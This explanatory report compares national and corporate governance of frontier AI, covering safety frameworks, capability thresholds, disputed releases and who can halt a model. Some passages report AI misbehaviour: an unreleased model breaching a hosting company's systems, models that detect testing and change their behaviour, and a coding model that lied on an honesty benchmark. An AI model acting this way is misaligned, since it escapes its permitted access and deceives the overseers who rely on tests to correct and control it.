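# National and corporate governance of advanced AI: how they differ and how well they work

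## Who governs advanced AI, and with what powers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems did a single job. Models gain these abilities through training rather than being programmed by hand. Engineers run huge amounts of data through a network of simple processing units while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them (the "weights"), then refine the result with further training. Companies sell the finished models as chatbots and as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini.

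*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability. It sets no minimum for size or computing power because the frontier moves as models improve and as people connect them to new tools. Some laws instead count the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure. The two methods can classify the same model differently. Developers now also make models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and a count of training computation doesn't include that.

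Few organisations can afford to build the most advanced AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In 2024 US developers produced 64.5% of the models that the research group Epoch AI counted as notable, and Chinese developers 24.2%. Because of the expense, university researchers cannot rebuild a frontier model to check what its maker reports about it. The makers also have internal models stronger than anything the public can use. A government that wants to know what a frontier model can do mostly has to get the information, or access to the model, from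 the company.

### The risks

Rules for frontier AI address three kinds of severe risk. The first is misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to help make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system, which can happen without a malicious user. The third is wide social harm from ordinary use on a large scale, such as lost jobs or a weakening of people's ability to make their own decisions.

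Bengio and colleagues classify the field in much the same way, but they put loss of control under malfunctions. Their evidence ended before December 2025, and they judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape control. That judgement is now dated, because in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI regained control, so this was a real loss of control but not the irrecoverable kind that worries researchers most.

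Companies write their rules mainly to address misuse and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and its definition of severe harm includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most widespread social harms, such as unemployment or a slow decline in people's skills, fall outside documents of this type because they don't happen in a single incident.

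### Six instruments

Governments and companies govern advanced AI through six main instruments. In the table, the executive orders row describes the United States and the test bodies row describes the United Kingdom.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company | The company itself | Its own officers and board; a regulator only where a law adds a duty to comply | The company |
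| Company board | Directors, through their decisions | Executives and staff | The directors, who can overrule or replace executives | The directors and whoever appoints them |
| Voluntary pledge, such as the White House accord of September 2026 | Companies together with a government | The companies that sign | No court; the press and public opinion | The signatories, any of which can walk away |
| Statute, such as the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 | A legislature | Every company within its scope | Regulators and courts | The legislature |
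| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only through powers that existing law gives those agencies | The administration | The president or a successor |
| Government test body | A minister | Its own staff | Nobody can force a company to cooperate | The government of the day |

The arrangements in the first row vary. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Not every change loosened the policy, since the trust gained the power in April to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

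According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the board and the trust must also both approve individual decisions when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk. A marginal risk argument holds that a new model adds little to the danger that existing models already create.

Presidents can make and undo executive orders quickly. President Trump revoked a Biden-era requirement for safety review on 20 January 2025, then signed a voluntary version on 2 June 2026 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Companies can now give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the order as encouraging companies to take part without requiring them to. The text leaves little room for another reading, because a clause quoted in Washington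 Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* denies that the order authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a good deal of expertise but almost no power. Ministers set it up in November 2023 without legislation. It tests models before release when companies let it, but it cannot compel disclosure, demand changes or block a release. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six governance arrangements, Rost (2026) rated the institute's accountability "adequate" because it publishes its evaluations, but rated it "failing" on outside power to correct or halt a system. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, and another analyst might rate it higher, but its lack of legal powers is a matter of record. The EU AI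 Act, by contrast, gives authorities the power to withdraw systems that do not comply.

### Two ways for a rule to bind

A statute binds a company because a regulator can take the company to court and a judge can order a penalty. The company cannot end that duty itself. Its own policies bind it only by its own choice, and it can change or withdraw them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after determining that its upcoming system Astra might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattack, Axios reported. A company can have good reasons to revise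 a rule just as a model approaches it, since that is when the company learns whether the rule makes sense, but outsiders cannot require it to disclose those reasons. Rost found that when Anthropic revised its policy in 2025, no external body could demand a justification or impose a consequence.

Voluntary policies can still constrain a company, because employees can hold their managers to a written policy. Anthropic's includes anonymous channels for reporting violations and protection from retaliation.

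The two kinds of rule also mix. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the company still chooses most of the wording, but the state can act if the company departs from it. OpenAI has two frameworks, so "its safety framework" could mean either. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, is the one for California and the EU. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's own approach, includes practices beyond what the law requires, and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI largely controls even the legal document. Its legal department oversees updates, a board committee oversees material changes, and the company has 30 days after such a change to publish its reasons.

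### What counts as effective

A rule can exist without anyone having control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for control. Identifiable people and institutions must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They must also be accountable if they fail to act. The power to warn, audit, publish or recommend a halt does not qualify. By this standard, the UK institute can detect problems but does not have control.

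Rosenbacke and colleagues separate this institutional control from technical control, which concerns whether anyone can monitor or shut down the system. Institutional control depends on technical control, because people cannot stop a system from doing something they cannot see. A system can also have a working off switch that nobody has the information, authority, independence and time to use. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so some caution is warranted about the remedies they propose. Their definition of institutional control does not depend on those remedies and draws on long-standing ideas about public accountability.

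Under this definition, an arrangement for governing AI is effective to the extent that each of five questions has an answer backed by real power, early enough to affect what happens.

1. Who writes the rule? A developer that drafts its own can set the threshold at a level it expects to be able to live with.
2. What triggers it? The trigger may be a date, an amount of computing power, a test result or an incident. One of Anthropic's triggers is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. The company revised its wording in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. The vaguer the trigger, the more depends on who interprets it.
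3. Who can check? What matters is whether outsiders see the evidence and whether the company chooses and pays them. Access may still fall short, because some recent models detect that they are under test and change their behaviour, as Rost points out.
4. Who can stop the model? Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop that nobody has ever used or tested as a claim, not a fact. They also warn against scoring an overseer by the number of stops. The number of decisions that changed after a challenge tells more.
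5. What follows a breach? It may be a fine, a forced withdrawal, bad publicity or nothing at all.

Timing affects all five. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, so a regulator who objects a week later is too late to stop the release.

### Existence, obedience and effect

People who argue about AI governance often confuse three claims: that a rule exists, that companies obey it, and that obeying it reduces risk.

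The existence of governance arrangements is the easiest thing to establish. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Because this kind of assessment counts arrangements, a country can do well before its institutions have had to handle a difficult case.

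Compliance is harder to observe. Rosenbacke and colleagues use a term from organisational sociology, "decoupling", for when an organisation adopts a structure that makes it look legitimate but carries on as before. A committee can meet without influencing anything, and staff can routinely bypass a policy that is binding on paper. Outsiders have seldom been able to tell when this happens. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, and no standardised audits. A study they cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Anthropic has promised a third-party review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its main procedures and not substantive outcomes, so a clean result could not show that the policy works.

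Evidence that rules reduce risk is the scarcest of all. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management to be limited, chiefly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. They also considered it too early to assess the new laws in any detail. Some of the difficulty will probably last, because catastrophes are rare. A year without one proves little, and nobody can observe what would have happened that year without the rules. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Frontier frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power, so there is no agreed measure of risk for a rule to reduce.

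Without outcome data, the best available evidence of how well governance works is the powers that people hold and their record of using them. Better data would have to begin with incident reports, and progress on these has been slow. Fewer than 30% of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had a relatively stable system for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

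## How company safety policies tie safeguards to capabilities

In a safety framework, a company promises to put a particular safeguard in place before going further if its model becomes able to do a particular dangerous thing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

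The promise is conditional because nobody knows in advance which model will develop a dangerous ability. Older high-risk industries became safer partly by learning from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some possible harms are global or irreversible and a model's abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably. A company therefore has to decide how it will respond before a model becomes dangerous.

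### From a named risk to a decision

Stelling and colleagues wrote their study at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They recommend a kind of framework in which a company goes through six steps.

1. Name a risk and work out how the harm would come about. For example, someone with little training might use a chatbot to produce a dangerous virus.
2. Choose something measurable that stands in for the risk, such as how much better novices plan laboratory work with the model than without it. Stelling and colleagues call this a key risk indicator.
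3. Set a threshold on that indicator, with a safety margin in case the ability appears earlier than expected.
4. State which safeguard the company must have above the threshold, and how well it must work. A filter might have to stop a given share of attempts to get round it. This second measure is a key control indicator.
5. Test the model, trying hard to draw out everything it can do.
6. Decide. If the safeguard meets its standard, the company can go ahead. If not, it should pause development or release until the safeguard does.

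The two thresholds should follow from a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm the company will accept. Without one, nobody can tell whether the safeguard in step 4 is strong enough for the danger in step 2.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it reviewed, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Nine policies had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven required tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. This is a serious omission in the other five, because a model can cross a threshold without triggering safeguards if the tests underestimate it.

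Companies also have to choose when safeguards must be ready. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, a model at the "High" level needs security controls during development and effective safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### A threshold for biological weapons

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It covers the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon of a known type. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic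 damages".

For models above that line, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". The label comes from earlier versions of the policy. GovAI explains that AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were the sets of safeguards Anthropic had to have ready at each level of capability. The main safeguard is a group of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers. They must be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier generation of the same filters. Anthropic also controls which trusted users may work without the filters, maintains security controls, and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model past its safeguards.

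The policy therefore specifies a risk, a threshold and a safeguard, but no measurable indicator. Anthropic says that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It does run relevant tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, METR describes trials of how much the model helped novices, an assessment of how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a set of biology questions. But the policy sets no score that separates helping "significantly" from helping a little. Anthropic's own experts weigh the results, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company defends this as flexibility at a time of rapid change, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

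The policy sets a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to share what it learns about specific threats with policymakers. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the whole industry, with safeguards and security that would hold even against well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. The company's own commitment therefore increases much less than the danger does between the lower weapons threshold and this one.

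Thresholds that sound alike can also measure different things. OpenAI's "High" level for biology compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A fixed baseline is useful because it keeps a company from judging each new model against the previous one. But because the three baselines differ, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

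### What twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues measured how much of this apparatus the twelve published frameworks contained. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a score for an imaginary company that had adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. It scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, but they would still miss almost half of the available marks.

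| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (the safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow committees, risk officers and audits from older industries. Older industries offer less help with analysing the risks of frontier AI, and some of the methods are still being developed. That would explain why even the imaginary company scored only 39% on analysis.

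Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Such a company still sets a tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders have no stated standard they can use to check whether it has been relaxed. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific between versions. When a company had not published a list of changes with reasons, they could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat from the commitment.

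Company safety policies use their loosest wording for the most important decisions. For major steps like pausing development, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" and leave unclear who has the final say. A policy can therefore be included in METR's count of those with halting conditions without committing the company to much. Several companies also judge their risk relative to that of competitors. If they all do so, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rule.

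Independent oversight was mostly missing. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet listed. They tended to offer research plans instead of safeguards against loss of control. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping a company learn than at helping outsiders hold it to account.

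The study scores documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. It also checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The scoring involves judgement, although the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score. The criteria are largely SaferAI's own and follow a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. They hold a young industry to the practices of industries with decades of experience, so a score of 34% shows how far a company is from that ideal rather than whether it passed or failed.

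The ranking is also out of date. Anthropic's score is for a version of its safety policy that it replaced in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment, and OpenAI has since begun rewriting its framework. The general findings are less outdated than the individual scores. For instance, Anthropic's current threshold for biological weapons still depends on the word "significantly".

### Three disputed releases

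In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, published a safety framework with a numerical threshold, which should leave less room for argument than a qualitative one. The framework barred xAI from releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. This account comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies.

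xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts as an agent, and that seems right, since a person may not be reading each thing it writes. In effect, xAI settled which models the number covered only when one of them exceeded it. The framework had left room for this. In its opening description, which METR quotes, xAI refers to thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize". The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this figure an honesty rate, but a score that passes a ceiling on lying must be a rate of lying.

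Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Midas asked whether Google had published new evaluations for the update. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had shown the update to be safe.

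Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is plausible but unconfirmed. A high score on reasoning puzzles doesn't show that a model can help with a weapon. But the commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, covers any material increase in performance, and a score that more than doubles seems clearly material. Google may have kept its promise to test if it ran the additional evaluations before launch, but without published results, outsiders had only the spokesperson's word.

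OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Nobody disputed the classification, but people disagreed about which safeguards it required. Gallagher says they included safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later in the report it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

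OpenAI said in its defence that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler examined the text and found no ambiguity. The general rule that METR quotes doesn't settle the matter, because it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" without specifying whether the risk from a model skilled at hacking includes what the model might do on its own initiative.

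OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. As OpenAI reads its policy, the safeguards depend on a finding that the company cannot reliably make, so a model could have this ability without triggering them. No independent body could rule on the question before the release.

Gallagher's article argues a position, and it is also the source for the companies' replies. But the basic facts are specific, and the replies mostly dispute what the rules meant. Each company was interpreting a rule that applied to a model it wanted to release. xAI argued about which models its limit covered, Google about whether it had a new model to test, and OpenAI about which safeguard was required.

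A strict threshold can also distort the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed the threshold could force a costly slowdown. He does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Any company that evaluates its own models has the same incentive, even if its staff are honest.

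Some lapses are small and undisputed. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the evaluation interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting its own lapses, but this is another case of a company changing a rule after failing to meet it.

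### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

The hardest threshold to apply concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models make each generation arrive sooner, developers have less time to prepare every other safeguard. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold as then defined. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

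Under version 3.4 of the policy, a model can meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it without such a model if the pace of progress doubles. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the pace of progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress.

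The baseline is also demanding. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The rule can apply before the doubling happens, because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" it.

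That wording became important on 2 November, when Anthropic warned in a prospectus for investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It had not placed any current model above the threshold, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews. Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, and that it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than double, although METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

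Eight days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared the successive versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, it had written in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

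A good argument for acting on a forecast is that benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

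Several of Anthropic's plans apply once the threshold is met. The company plans to complete ambitious research projects on security and to log all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for threats from staff or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans to systematically assess Claude's behaviour and tendencies, and to publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. Its own testers are to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them.

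Some of this work began before the announcement. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached its jailbreak-testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early. To check the result, the company compared an automated system with the bug bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters between April and September.

Anthropic's firmest duty is to obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic had declared the threshold met based on future models, while saying that its newest released model fell short. On a literal reading, the announcement did not require an external review for any model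 that Anthropic had named.

Meeting the threshold did not trigger an automatic pause. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development and release, but only under conditions that depend on what competitors are doing. For example, if Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the prospectus, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports.

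On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay to training as well. The timing and stated reason fit the threshold. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards principles he proposes for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

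Anthropic has acknowledged that safety policies may need a rule about the speed of research as well as rules about releasing dangerous models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a framework on the subject, in a roadmap dated 19 October, three weeks before it declared the threshold met.

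## Who inside a company can stop a model

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say on whether to release a model. Testers supply the evidence, committees advise, and directors can intervene or replace the chief executive. Anyone else who wants to stop a release has to persuade the chief executive or find someone able and willing to overrule the decision.

In the table below, the OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business.

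| Developer | Who approves a release | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a few cases, or by changing directors |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee; the foundation's board, by changing the company's directors |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils and executives; final authority unclear | Alphabet's executives and board |
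| Meta | Senior executives | The board, which Mark Zuckerberg's votes elect |
| xAI | Executives, with no procedure linking test results to the decision | The board of its owner, SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls |

There is no publicly known case of a board, trust or board committee stopping a release that a company's executives wanted.

### From the test team to the signature

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports from the company's securities filing and safety policy that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to go ahead. The company can delay a model, restrict who uses it or keep it from general release. A board committee helps oversee safety and security. However, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on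 AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on a release.

The exception is that the board and the trust must both approve any risk report that relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk. Presumably management is the first to judge how heavily a report relies on that argument. Sharma suggests that investors ask who makes sure the company has both approvals before it proceeds.

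Anthropic's executives have used their own power to hold models back. They restricted access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in November 2026 they paused the general release of new advanced models.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also let leaders act without waiting for the group. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommended ending leadership's power to override the group. One argument for keeping that power is that executives answer for the whole company and an advisory group may be too cautious. OpenAI doesn't publish how often its leaders reject the group's advice, so outsiders can't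 tell how much influence the group has.

OpenAI has also reorganised the people who do the testing. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. TNW also lists earlier changes that are less open to dispute. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had promised 20% of its computing power, in May 2024, and disbanded its successor in February 2026. A team can hardly act as an independent check on managers who can break it up, though none of these changes proves that testing got worse.

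Google DeepMind's process is harder to follow. The February 2025 version of its safety framework listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model neared a capability threshold, but did not say which of them had to. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of executives. The institute also found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of a threshold to a decision about release. Consistent with this, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model had exceeded the company's published limit on lying.

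### Ordinary companies and public benefit corporations

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX work this way, but their founders hold most of the votes through shares with extra voting rights. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholders, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, are also the chief executives, so the boards cannot realistically remove them against their will. Each can stop a model at his company, but nobody else inside it has a reliable way to stop a model he wants to release.

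Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

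In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how being a public benefit corporation can change what a company's directors may do. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that objection against the price. Similarly, the directors of an AI company with this legal form can accept a loss to delay a model.

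The law does not make them do so. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholder and public interests.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust to represent its public purpose in board elections. The trust holds a single special share, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

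According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy or daily management. Except when approving a risk report, trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to rely on the directors they had chosen, or replace them with people willing to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Replacing directors would be a drastic way to delay one model, and it might take longer than the release itself.

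The trust's four seats on Anthropic's seven-member board give it a majority only when all four are filled. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in the post *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one was vacant in early October 2026. The trust had chosen three of the remaining six directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted to overrule him and the other three had backed him, he would have had the deciding vote.

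The trust also had an empty seat at the end of that month. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. That seems fair, because the trustees are capable and independent but would probably need outside advice to judge whether Anthropic's tests had missed something.

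### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, and investors with voting preferred shares elected a third. For the listing, Anthropic created one special share for a company that its seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Public investors have the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

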